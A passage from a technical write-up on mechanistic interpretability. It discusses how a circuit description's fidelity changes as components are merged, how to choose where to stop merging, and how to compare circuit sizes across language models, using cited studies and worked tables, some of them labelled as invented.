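With five layers, $\lambda = 1$, $\lVert W\rVert = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.3 if $\eta$ is 0 and 0.8 if $\eta$ is 1. Doubling the mismatch only doubles the bound, but merging more neurons can also increase $\eta$, which makes the bound grow faster. The bound is a worst case. In the experiments, the error on new inputs was mostly much smaller than on the inputs used to choose the replacements.

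The bound also suggests that the curve depends on which layers the researcher merges first. *DeepAbstract* (2020), an earlier method for merging neurons, starts near the output because errors there pass through fewer layers. In that order, fidelity may decline slowly at first, then faster once merging reaches the early layers, even if neurons in all layers are equally similar.

### How measurement creates or hides a threshold

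Small, equal errors can look like a sudden failure if the measure only records the model's top answer. Suppose a model's logit for "Austin" is 3 higher than its logit for "Dallas", and each merge reduces this margin by 0.5. For simplicity, these are the only two possible answers in the table.

| Merges | Margin in logits | Probability of "Austin" | KL divergence from the original (nats) | Top answer |
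|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 0 | Austin |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.03 | Austin |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 0.17 | Austin |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | Tie |
| 7 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.76 | Dallas |
| 8 | −1 | 27% | 1.07 | Dallas |

The margin falls in a straight line, KL divergence rises slowly and then faster, and the top answer changes at the seventh merge. Nothing special happens inside the network at that point. With a starting margin of 5 logits, the top answer would change at the eleventh merge instead.

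The example assumes every error pushes in the same direction. If each merge is equally likely to raise or lower the margin by 0.5, and the errors are independent, the typical total error after $m$ merges is only $0.5\sqrt{m}$. It reaches 3 logits after 36 merges, and the answer would then be wrong on about 16% of such prompts.

Averaging over prompts can instead hide real thresholds. Suppose each of 100 prompts depends on a different distinction, and each merge from 1 to 100 makes the description fail on one more prompt. Average accuracy then falls by one percentage point per merge, even though the description fails abruptly on each prompt. The worst result over all prompts would drop to zero at the first merge. Plotting each prompt separately, or at least showing the distribution of failure points, avoids both distortions.

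A third effect comes from the choice of horizontal axis. Suppose a circuit has 512 components and the error of a description with $k$ groups is $1/k$. The first 504 merges, which leave 8 groups, raise the error only to 0.125, and the last seven raise it to 1. The error seems to jump at the very end when plotted against the number of merges, but it rises more gradually when plotted against the logarithm of the number of groups, doubling each time the number of groups halves. Both plots are accurate, so a claim about a threshold should hold on more than one scale.

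Small errors can also compound over long outputs. If a merged description gets each token right 99.9% of the time, it reproduces a 200-token answer exactly in 82% of cases. At 99% per token, it does so in only 13%.

### Measured curves for merged neurons

Nobody seems to have published a fidelity curve for merging the components of a language-model circuit. The closest measurements come from research on making networks smaller, where researchers merge neurons or larger parts and then test the reduced network. These tests usually measure performance on a task, which is narrower than fidelity to the original network's computation.

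Chau and colleagues traced such curves for networks that classify small images of digits, clothes or everyday objects. Their method keeps some neurons in each layer and approximates each removed neuron as a weighted sum of the kept ones. Suppose a removed neuron has outgoing weights (1, 2), and its output is approximated as half that of a kept neuron with outgoing weights (−1, 3). The method adds half of the removed neuron's weights to the kept neuron's, which become (−0.5, 4). A kept neuron can take over parts of many removed neurons, so the method does not divide neurons into separate groups.

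They compared this method with two that do group neurons. *DeepAbstract* clusters neurons with similar activations and keeps one representative of each cluster. Bisimulation merges neurons with similar incoming weights. The researchers measured accuracy on images they had not used for training or for choosing the replacements.

| Network | Method | Neurons removed before a clear loss of accuracy |
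|---|---|---|
| Digits or clothes, 3 layers of 100 neurons | Weighted sums | About 60% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 400 or more | Weighted sums | About 80% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 400 or more | Bisimulation | About 55% |
| Everyday objects, 3 layers of 2,500 | Weighted sums | No similar plateau |

In the direct comparison on a digit network, weighted sums did better than *DeepAbstract* at every size, and *DeepAbstract* did better than bisimulation, so the length of the plateau depends on the method as well as the network. Chau and colleagues think the object classifier may lack a plateau because such networks are harder to train well on that task.

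Wider networks kept their accuracy until a larger share of their neurons had been removed, then lost it more steeply. Part of this may come from measuring the share removed rather than the number left. Removing 60% of 100 neurons leaves 40 per layer, while removing 80% of 400 leaves 80, so the wider network does not keep its accuracy down to a smaller size. The curves also show accuracy rather than output scores, which may have been changing steadily throughout the plateau. Networks with many spare neurons are a favourable case for merging. Researchers usually prune a circuit before merging it, which removes some of the redundancy.

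A method from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) replaces a group of neurons with a single constant and passes the resulting uncertainty to the next layer. It is designed for neurons whose outputs stay close to one value. Because the constant does not vary with the input, the method is closer to ablation than to replacing the group with a summary that does.

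*Cluster Paths* (2025) comes close to plotting fidelity against the amount of merging. For a network that classifies hair attributes in photographs, it shows how well cluster labels predict the network's decisions as the number of clusters in the final layer changes. But each cluster is a set of similar activation patterns across a whole layer, so the paper merges states of the layer and does not show how fidelity changes when one summary replaces several neurons.

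### Measured losses for merged experts

The largest networks in which researchers have measured merging are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many subnetworks called experts, which can be merged to save memory. For each token, a router selects which experts to use and how to weight them.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derive the error from merging two experts with outputs $f_i$ and $f_j$. The router gives them weights $g_i$ and $g_j$, and $r = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ is the first expert's share. If the merged expert always uses the same share $\alpha$, the average squared error is

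$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2\big].$$

The error is zero if the share never changes or the experts always give the same output. This matches the earlier result for components with a single reader, where a better weight could remove all the error except the part caused by a varying ratio.

They then tested two merging methods, HC-SMoE and M-SMoE. HC-SMoE clusters experts by their average outputs, and M-SMoE clusters them by how the router uses them. Both average the weights of the experts in each cluster. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer.

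| Test | Original | HC-SMoE, 25% fewer experts | HC-SMoE, 50% fewer | M-SMoE, 25% fewer | M-SMoE, 50% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72.1 | 67.4 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 45.1 |
| Coding | 55.8 | 50.5 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 84.9 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 83.1 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 49.7 | 0.8 | 80.5 | 72.5 |

In seven of the eight series, the second reduction causes a larger loss than the first. The exception is M-SMoE on multiple choice, which loses 16.3 points in the first reduction and 10.7 in the second. Two reduced sizes are enough to show that losses accelerate, but not whether there is a threshold between those sizes.

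The measured damage from merging also depends on the test. When HC-SMoE halves the number of experts, the merged model keeps three quarters of its original multiple-choice score but almost none of its creative-writing score. The creative-writing loss depends partly on the model. In GLM-4.5-Air, another mixture-of-experts model, the creative-writing score fell from 83.9 to 59.3 with HC-SMoE and to 39.1 with M-SMoE.

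Multiple-choice tests use only the model's scores for the given answers, whereas writing and coding require the model to continue from its own output, so errors can accumulate. Lasby and colleagues found that as the text got longer, the merged models' predictions diverged from the original model's faster than the pruned model's did. Accumulating errors probably explain part of the gap between the tests.

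Group sizes matter as well as the number of groups. HC-SMoE leaves many experts unmerged and puts most of the others into a few clusters of several dozen. Limiting clusters to 32 experts sharply reduced coding performance. Combining many unimportant experts in one large group may work better than spreading the merging evenly. A random control needs the same group sizes as the clustering it is compared with, because equal-sized groups would not account for this.

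The prompts used to choose the merges also had a large effect. When the researchers chose merges or removals using general web text instead of code, coding accuracy fell sharply, and some of the reduced models scored zero. A fidelity curve could fall steeply for a similar reason if the prompts for fitting and testing differ.

These results may overstate how much faithfulness a circuit diagram loses when its components are merged. Averaging the weights of two experts creates a new function that may resemble neither of them, while a group summary keeps the original weights and discards only the differences between members' activations.

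*DPMA* (2026) presents a method that compresses mixture-of-experts models by removing experts, merging them, or absorbing removed experts into the remaining ones. Averaged over eight tests and five degrees of compression, accuracy was 45.7% with removal alone and 47.4% or 48.0% with all three operations, depending on the variant. Merging can therefore help as part of a mixed strategy, but because these figures average over the degrees of compression, they don't show whether accuracy falls gradually or at a threshold.

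### What pruning curves can contribute

Fidelity curves are much more common for pruning than for merging, but a threshold in a pruning curve does not imply one in a merging curve. Suppose heads A and B each supply a signal of 1, and a later component works as long as it receives at least 1. Pruning A alone doesn't change the output, but pruning both heads stops the later component from working, so fidelity drops sharply. Merging the heads while keeping their total signal doesn't change the output, so the merging curve stays flat.

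But in the first example of A and B feeding into C, pruning B while it was barely active caused a smaller error than merging it with A.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how pruning data could still guide a test of merging. It examines a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Adding attention heads one at a time produced a six-head circuit with 97.3% of the full model's score, but guessing earns about half the maximum score. The circuit recovers about 94% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

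The researchers also removed the heads in pairs and compared the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. Most pairs of an early head and a head from a later cluster had nearly independent effects. Heads within each cluster had similar outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. This makes heads in the same cluster natural candidates for merging, and merging heads from different clusters would be a useful comparison. But removing heads can't show whether one number could replace several of them.

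## Choosing where to stop merging

A researcher with a complete fidelity curve still has to pick one grouping from it. One rule is to take the shortest description whose fidelity is above a chosen floor. Another is to add description length to lost fidelity, with a weight on one of them, and take the grouping with the lowest total. A researcher can also stop when further merging no longer shortens the description, or at a visible bend in the curve.

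The table applies the weighted sum to an invented curve for a circuit of 512 components. Loss is 1 minus fidelity, and the last three columns add a penalty for each group.

| Groups | Fidelity (invented) | Loss | Loss + 0.001 per group | Loss + 0.01 per group | Loss + 0.05 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.094 | 0.67 | 3.23 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
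| 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

### A floor or a weighted sum

A fidelity floor of 0.95 selects 32 groups, and a floor of 0.90 selects 16. The weighted sum is lowest at 32 groups when the penalty per group is 0.001, at 16 when it is 0.01, and at 8 when it is 0.05. The largest penalty selects a description with a fidelity of only 0.70 because going from 16 groups to 8 lowers the total penalty by 0.40 and raises the loss by only 0.22.

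A researcher can't easily say in advance how much fidelity to give up for one fewer group. On this curve a rough answer is enough, since any penalty between about 0.002 and 0.027 selects 16 groups. But the researcher can only find that range after tracing the curve.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer to minimize complexity while keeping faithfulness above a strict limit that the user sets. In ordinary statistics, adding the two terms of a description length (the model and the remaining error) helps keep the model from fitting noise. But researchers know a trained network's exact computation and can run it on any input, so any mismatch between the explanation and the network is an error in the explanation. Researchers can therefore treat the two terms separately instead of adding them.

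The argument shows that the two terms can be separated, but not that adding them is a mistake. A more practical reason for a floor is to prevent the outcome in the last column, where a short description is chosen despite predicting badly.

Gauderis and colleagues also apply the limit to each part of the explanation, so each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct its own computation within a set tolerance. This matters for merged circuits because an overall fidelity of 0.92 could come from sixteen slightly inaccurate groups or from fifteen good ones and one very bad one.

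A fidelity floor can make the choice unstable. In the table, 32 groups only just meet the floor of 0.95. If a new set of prompts gave 0.945, the rule would select 64 groups, doubling the number because of a drop of about half a percentage point. It is safer to compare the floor with the lower end of a confidence interval and to report the fidelity of the neighbouring groupings.

According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers pruning a circuit usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a faithfulness score of at least 0.8. This threshold has no special meaning for merging, because grouping components doesn't by itself change the score.

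### Stopping when merging no longer shortens the description

Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping at which the change in description length crosses zero. Their clustering objective ignores prediction error, so this rule would select the same grouping whether that grouping's fidelity was 0.92 or 0.40. The researcher must also choose $\alpha$, which largely determines how far merging goes.

The change in length can cross zero more than once, especially when the algorithm picks pairs partly at random. Suppose five successive merges change the length by −5, −3, +1, −4 and +6 bits. Stopping at the first crossing saves 8 bits, but continuing to the fourth merge saves 11. *Scalable inference of spatial regions and temporal signatures from time series* (2026) describes a method for grouping neighbouring places that merges until one group is left, then selects the stage with the lowest total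 length. This avoids having to choose between crossings and takes almost no extra computation.

If the total includes lost fidelity, stopping where its change crosses zero gives the same number of groups as minimizing the weighted sum, as long as the total has only one low point. With a penalty of 0.01 per group, the totals in the table change by −0.30, −0.13, +0.14 and +0.26 from one row to the next. The change turns from negative to positive at 16 groups, where the total is lowest.

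### Why a visible bend can move

Looking for a bend is called the elbow method. Researchers often use it with k-means, plotting the squared error against the number of clusters. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues for abandoning it, partly because the two axes measure different things, so the angle between two segments of the curve depends on how the axes are scaled.

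The invented curve shows how much this can matter. Suppose each group takes up 1 mm on the horizontal axis and straight lines connect the five points. The table shows how sharply the line turns at each of the three middle points for different heights of the fidelity axis, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Height of the fidelity axis | Turn at 8 groups | Turn at 16 groups | Turn at 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
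| 10 mm | 21° | 14° | 1° |
| 100 mm | 12° | 59° | 7° |
| 1,000 mm | 1° | 26° | 30° |

The sharpest bend is at 8, 16 or 32 groups depending on the plot's height, although the data are the same. A plot a metre high is impractical, but one 100 mm high with 0.1 mm per group has the same angles.

Another way to define the bend is as the point furthest from a straight line between the two ends of the curve. Stretching an axis doesn't change which point is furthest, but extending the curve can. On the invented curve, the furthest point is at 16 groups, but it moves to 32 if the plot also includes the starting point, with 512 single-component groups and a fidelity of 1.

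Schubert found the same problem in the software library pyclustering, which uses a distance of this kind. On data with 25 true clusters, the library chose 8 when the plot went up to 50 clusters and 10 when the plot went up to 100. Other bend-finding rules gave answers from 3 to 38 on the same data. Several rules also found four or five clusters in points spread evenly over a square, which have no clusters.

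Error falls as the number of clusters grows even when the data have no real clusters, so Schubert recommends comparing the observed curve with the one expected from unstructured data. *The elbow statistic* (2026) turns such a comparison into a significance test, but the result depends on how unstructured data are defined. For a circuit, the random groupings described earlier would be a natural baseline.

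Some bends appear because the clustering algorithm finds a poor solution at one size. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) proves that this can't happen for one family of nested clusterings, where every solution is optimal and the curve of the clustering objective is always convex. The proof doesn't cover a network's fidelity or make the units of the two axes comparable.

In the invented curve, the large drop in fidelity of 0.22 between 16 and 8 groups is still worth reporting. A researcher can report it without claiming that 16 is the circuit's natural number of groups.

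### How the intended use sets the floor

The right fidelity floor and the test it applies to both depend on what the description is for. Suppose the 16-group description has a fidelity of 0.92 on ordinary prompts, 0.90 when someone changes a whole group and 0.55 when someone changes a single member. With a floor of 0.90, 16 groups are enough for predicting ordinary outputs or steering a whole group, but not for predicting the effect of changing one member.

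If the description is meant to predict ordinary outputs, the test prompts should resemble those it will be used on. Components that always fire together can share a group even if their effects differ. The faithfulness floor can be fairly low if a wrong prediction does little harm.

For steering, researchers should test the merged description by changing whole groups by the amounts they plan to use. Components with different effects can stay in the same group if steering always changes them in the same proportions.

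Predicting the effect of changing one member of a merged group requires a more detailed description. In the earlier example, the merged description of A and B was right while the two kept their usual ratio but wrong when someone set A alone to zero. A researcher who wants to edit A should keep it separate, but can leave components merged in distant parts of the diagram.

Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest deciding how robust a decomposition should be by asking which combinations of components a researcher might realistically remove, and on which inputs. Requiring robustness to every combination could rule out good descriptions, because an adversarial search can exploit small random interference from many unused components to change the output. Testing the members of a merged group separately is also stricter than necessary if the researcher will only ever remove them together.

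One decomposition can also serve several purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a function to predict how accurate a description has to be before each component is worth including. Readers could then choose a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one. Their method would vary how many components are pruned, and a stored series of nested merges could similarly let readers choose how coarsely components are grouped.

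Some uses don't require a minimum level of fidelity. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons so that if fixing some input features guarantees the merged network's classification while the other features vary within a set range, fixing them also guarantees the original network's classification. This holds however coarse the merge is, though a very coarse merge may leave some true guarantees unproven.

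### Splitting only the groups that cause errors

If 16 groups fall short of the floor, going back to 32 may split many groups that were causing no errors. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use a more selective method to prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit:

1. Sort the neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether increasing them raises or lowers the final output. Split neurons with mixed effects into as many as four copies first.
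2. Merge neurons of the same type within a layer, choosing the weights so that the merged network's output is never lower than the original's.
3. Use a verification program to check whether the merged network can exceed the limit. If it can't, neither can the original.
4. If the program finds an input that exceeds the limit, run the original network on it. If the original stays within the limit, split some merged neurons to make the smaller network more accurate, and return to step 3.

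Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Elboher and colleagues tested the method on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In most cases it significantly improved the verification program's performance, and a small merged network was enough to complete the verification. Because the merged network is designed to overestimate the output, it would not reliably show the original's exact behaviour.

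Researchers can refine a merged circuit diagram by splitting one group at a time. To choose the group, they first approximate the activations of every group's members from that group's summary, then restore the true activations of each group in turn. The group whose restoration improves fidelity most is the first candidate for splitting. If its members have opposite effects, they can be split by sign. The improvements from different groups may not be additive, so researchers should repeat the measurement after each split. The final check needs new prompts and interventions, because the refined diagram may be faithful only on the ones used to choose the splits.

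Suppose two of the 16 groups, with 32 members each, cause much of the loss, and splitting each of those two in two raises fidelity from 0.92 to 0.95. The table compares this with splitting all 16 groups.

| Description | Groups | Extra bits to assign members | Possible connections between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups split | 16 | 0 | 120 |
| Two groups split | 18 | 71 | 153 |
| All groups split | 32 | 512 | 496 |

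Each member of a split group requires one bit to record its half. Identifying the two split groups takes another 7 bits. Each split also adds one group to name and explain.

### Giving a group two summary numbers

Describing a group with two numbers sometimes works where splitting it doesn't. Suppose a group has three members whose activations, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, vary independently. One reader receives $x_1 + x_3$ and another receives $x_2 + x_3$. No single number predicts both inputs. Splitting the members into two groups with one number each also fails, because any two members that stay together affect the readers in different proportions. Keeping all three in one group with two numbers, $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$, predicts both inputs exactly.

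For linear readers, the best two-number summary is always at least as accurate as the best split into two groups, because a split is a two-number summary in which each number depends on only the members of one group.

The extra accuracy makes the description longer. A group with 32 members and 10 readers needs 32 weights to compute one summary number and 10 to predict the readers' inputs, or 42 in total. Two summary numbers for the whole group need 84. If the group is split in half instead, each member contributes to only one number, so 52 weights are enough. At 8 bits per weight, the second number adds 336 bits, while the split adds 112, including 32 bits to assign members to the two halves.

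Two numbers are therefore most useful when no split works well. The diagram looks the same with them, so the label needs a definition of each one.

### Different descriptions for different inputs

A single description may also fail because the network handles some inputs differently from others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider causal models that predict, say, 70% of interchange interventions correctly. It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether such a model is mostly right or completely misleading. They combine several simple causal models and use each one only for the inputs it explains well.

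GPT-2 small was first trained to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, and it solved the task perfectly. Seven causal models were then considered, each with one intermediate variable. In three models the variable is one of the numbers, in three it is the sum of two of them, and in the last it is the sum of all three. The last model is trivial because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer.

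Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in the network. This method learns a set of directions in the residual stream that should carry the variable, then swaps the values along those directions between two inputs. The swap counts as correct if the output changes as the causal model predicts.

Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be swapped successfully. Between these layers, the models' accuracy changed gradually, and only the trivial one was fully correct. Of the three partial sums, $X + Y$ was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 can use $X$ but not $Z$ while it processes $Y$.

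The method for combining models works as follows:

1. For each causal model, test swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps are correct, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is.
2. Rank the inputs by their total scores, and add them to a set for as long as the average score within the set stays at or above the required accuracy.
3. Assign the largest set to its causal model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the inputs that are left.
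4. When no model can explain any more inputs accurately enough, assign the rest to the trivial model.

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues compared combined and single models at layer 7 on the addition task. When they required an accuracy of at least 0.9, combined models explained more inputs than single ones, and the full combination explained the most. When they lowered the requirement to 0.8, combined models no longer had an advantage.

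The second task was to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula joins two truth values, $X$ and $Y$, with AND or OR, and may negate either value or the whole expression, which gives 64 possible inputs. The table shows the share of inputs explained at layer 10.

| Intermediate variable | At 100% accuracy | At 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all explained inputs | 50% or less | 100% |
| Whether to negate $X$, or $X$ after that step | 75% | 100% |
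| Whether to negate $X$, or $X$ after both that step and any outer negation | 88% | 100% |

Combining models on this task therefore helps a great deal if a researcher requires perfect accuracy, but there is no reason to do it if an accuracy of 0.8 is enough.

These accuracies may be too high because they count only swaps between inputs in the same set. Dividing the 1,000 addition problems into ten equal sets would remove about 90% of the possible swaps from the test, and putting each input in its own set would leave nothing to test. Pîslar and colleagues also chose the sets using the same swaps they used to score them. A stronger test would choose the sets using some inputs and score them using others.

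The combined description must also specify which model applies to which input. With two causal models and the trivial one, this takes up to $\log_2 3$ bits per input, or about 101 bits for the 64 formulas and 1,585 bits for the 1,000 addition problems. A simple rule such as "when $X$ is at most 3" would be much shorter, but the method doesn't search for one.

Circuits can differ between inputs too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* created 32 variants of four tasks by changing details such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. It found a circuit for each variant and, for 136 pairs of variants across three models, checked whether each circuit was also faithful on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

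Some of the failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks for the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A high score on a mixed dataset can hide such differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on an equal mix of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit seems to have combined two mechanisms, since nearly all its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits.

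The paper's remedy is to cluster the inputs by which connections matter for each one, then find a separate circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, clustering largely separated the two variants, and in four of them, different circuits were clearly faithful on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. It is also unclear how to assign a new input to a cluster.

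Keeping two circuits separate need not double the length of the description, because they can share connections. In the pairs where neither circuit transferred, the median overlap was 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap have about 1.38 times as many distinct connections as one circuit. The description must also specify which circuit each connection belongs to and which inputs use which circuit, and merging each circuit's components separately adds a second set of groups and labels.

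Descriptions that are too input-specific become a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that invents a separate component for every training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input alone. This decomposition would meet any minimum level of faithfulness on the training inputs, but it would explain nothing about the network and would fail on new inputs. To guard against this, they require that the components needed for one input can be added to those needed for another without changing the output on either.

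The mixed circuit for addition and boxes comes fairly close to meeting that requirement, even though it combines two mechanisms. One circuit may therefore be enough to predict outputs on both tasks, but explaining which parts the network uses for each task requires two circuits.

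## Comparing fidelity curves across models

Two networks that do a task equally well may not be equally easy to describe. If one network's description stays faithful when its components are merged into 10 groups, and the other's stops being faithful at 40, the first network seems to have the simpler mechanism, though the gap could also come from the prompts, the scoring, the search or the starting components.

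### Matching the task and the score

Fidelity curves for a task are only worth comparing if both models can do the task. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 Small named the right person in 92% of sentences, while the much larger Llama 3.1 8B did so in 71%. Llama answered 96% of addition problems correctly and GPT-2 Small answered none, so a curve for addition in GPT-2 Small would only describe how the model fails. Even capable models make mistakes, often on different prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring the prompts a model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, a circuit agrees with it only if it gives the same wrong answer.

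The corrupted inputs also have to match, because they set the zero point of the faithfulness score. Suppose a model gives the right name a lead of 4 and a circuit gives it a lead of 2. If the corrupted input swaps the two names, the model should give the wrong name a lead of about 4, so the circuit scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If the corrupted input uses unrelated names, the lead is about 0, and the same circuit scores 2 / 4 = 0.5.

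Researchers also average the score in different ways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes faithfulness for each pair of prompts and takes the mean. Other studies average the logit differences first and compute a single ratio. For example, the clean and corrupted runs might differ by 8 on one pair and by 0.5 on another, and a circuit might recover 7.2 of the first difference and 0.1 of the second. The mean of the two scores, 0.9 and 0.2, is 0.55, but the single ratio is 7.3 / 8.5 = 0.86. With a floor of 0.85, the circuit passes only if the single ratio is used.

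The prompts must match too, since a circuit found on one variant of a task may fail on another. It may not be the best circuit for its own variant either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports scores for GPT-2 circuits that a simple gradient method found, each with 5% of the edges. On sentences with two people, the circuit found on such sentences scored 0.07, while one found on a different variant scored 0.42.

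### Matching the search

A circuit may look large only because the search method performed poorly. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two search methods at matched circuit sizes. ACDC tests the removal of edges one at a time, while EAP-IG uses gradients to score all edges independently and keeps the top ones. In their larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. They think EAP-IG does badly because edges chosen independently may not connect into a working circuit. Circuit size also depends on the search settings, as moving ACDC's pruning threshold one step up or down changed it by a factor of two or three.

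The two models need the same merging algorithm, number of random restarts and procedure for fitting group summaries. The same computing time covers much less of the search for a larger circuit, because one with 500 components has about 125,000 pairs that could merge first, while one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million.

### Counts and fractions

Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for the copying task show how much the unit used to measure circuit size can matter. For each model, the table gives the circuit they used to set the pruning threshold. The edge counts are calculated from the percentages.

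| Pythia model | Edges in the full graph | Share kept | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 941 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.50 |

The smallest model's circuit has the fewest edges but makes up the largest share of its model's edges. The 1B model complicates any trend with size because it has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, and so only an eighth as many edges. The 1.4B circuit is smaller than the 410M circuit in both number and share of edges, but its KL divergence is much higher, so it may be smaller only because it captures less of the model's behavior.

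The size of a merged circuit can be given as a number of groups or as a fraction of the original number of components. If a circuit of 128 components and one of 512 both keep a fidelity of 0.9 down to 16 groups, a reader has 16 groups to understand in each case, but the fractions are 12.5% and 3.1%. The number of groups is a better guide to how readable the diagram is, while the fraction tells us more about how much redundancy the original circuit contained. Neither measure includes the information needed to assign components to groups, which is 512 bits for the smaller circuit and 2,048 for the larger.

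### How the starting decomposition changes the curve

The fraction is only as meaningful as the starting number of components, which the researcher partly chooses when the components are learned features. A larger transcoder often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for it by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same language model. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. On average across layers, 57.0% of the features in a 4,000-feature transcoder had more than one match in a 32,000-feature transcoder.

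For their own method, which splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest decomposition and one with eight times the capacity. Training discourages splitting a mechanism across several pieces by switching unimportant pieces back on in many combinations. If several pieces duplicated parts of one mechanism, the spare copies would make the output too large.

The 2.7% may overstate the difference, because pieces from separate runs often have no match, and a piece with no match can't have several. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with a new random seed, the average similarity between the best-matching output directions was 0.48, just under the threshold for a match. For transcoders trained layer by layer, it was 0.81. The number of pieces in use is better evidence. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four capacities they tried,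 while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Feature splitting can make a merging curve look better than it should. If each feature in a 100-feature circuit splits into four near-copies, the finer version has 400 features, and the 300 merges that bring it back to 100 lose almost no fidelity. Its curve therefore has a long plateau. At 20 groups, the finer version has shrunk to 5% of its original size and the coarser version only to 20%, though both may give the same description. A researcher who used a large dictionary for one model and a small one for another could mistake this for a difference between the models.

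The type of component also affects the comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds circuits made of single neurons, and notes that the *MIB* benchmark uses much larger units, whole attention heads and MLPs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a partial correction that weights edges by how many of a node's neurons the circuit includes. Learned features need a different correction. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, an ordinary transcoder feature writes to one, and each of their own pieces belongs to a single matrix, so "one active component" means something different in each case.

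### The adversarial-training experiment

The closest thing to a controlled comparison avoids most of these problems by using two versions of the same model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two versions of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard version learned to predict the next token as usual. The robust version also had to do so after an attack shifted the input token vectors. The attack took ten steps in whatever direction raised the model's loss, within a limit of 10% of the average vector length. After training, the same kind of attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 nats and the robust model's by 0.36.

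Both versions still did the naming task with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.4%. Elimadi then used EAP-IG to rank all 32,491 edges between attention heads and MLPs, kept the top ones, and gave every other edge its value from a prompt with the names swapped. This method prunes edges rather than merging components. The table shows the smallest tested number of edges at which each circuit reached a given faithfulness score on 200 prompts.

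| Faithfulness score | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the fidelity level. At 70%, the standard model's circuit is smaller than the robustly trained model's. At 85% the two are the same size, and at 95% the standard model needs eight times as many edges. Elimadi treats circuits below 85% as too unfaithful to count, and so claims that robust training makes high-fidelity circuits smaller.

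Other signs of simplicity did not predict the result at 85%. With sparse autoencoders of the same size, the robust model had 26% fewer active features than the standard model at the relevant positions in the naming task (1,196 against 1,612). This also shows that models with dictionaries of the same size can start with different numbers of components. If both sets were merged into 100 groups, the number of groups would be 8.4% of the robust model's feature count and 6.2% of the standard model's.

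### Why the ranking reverses

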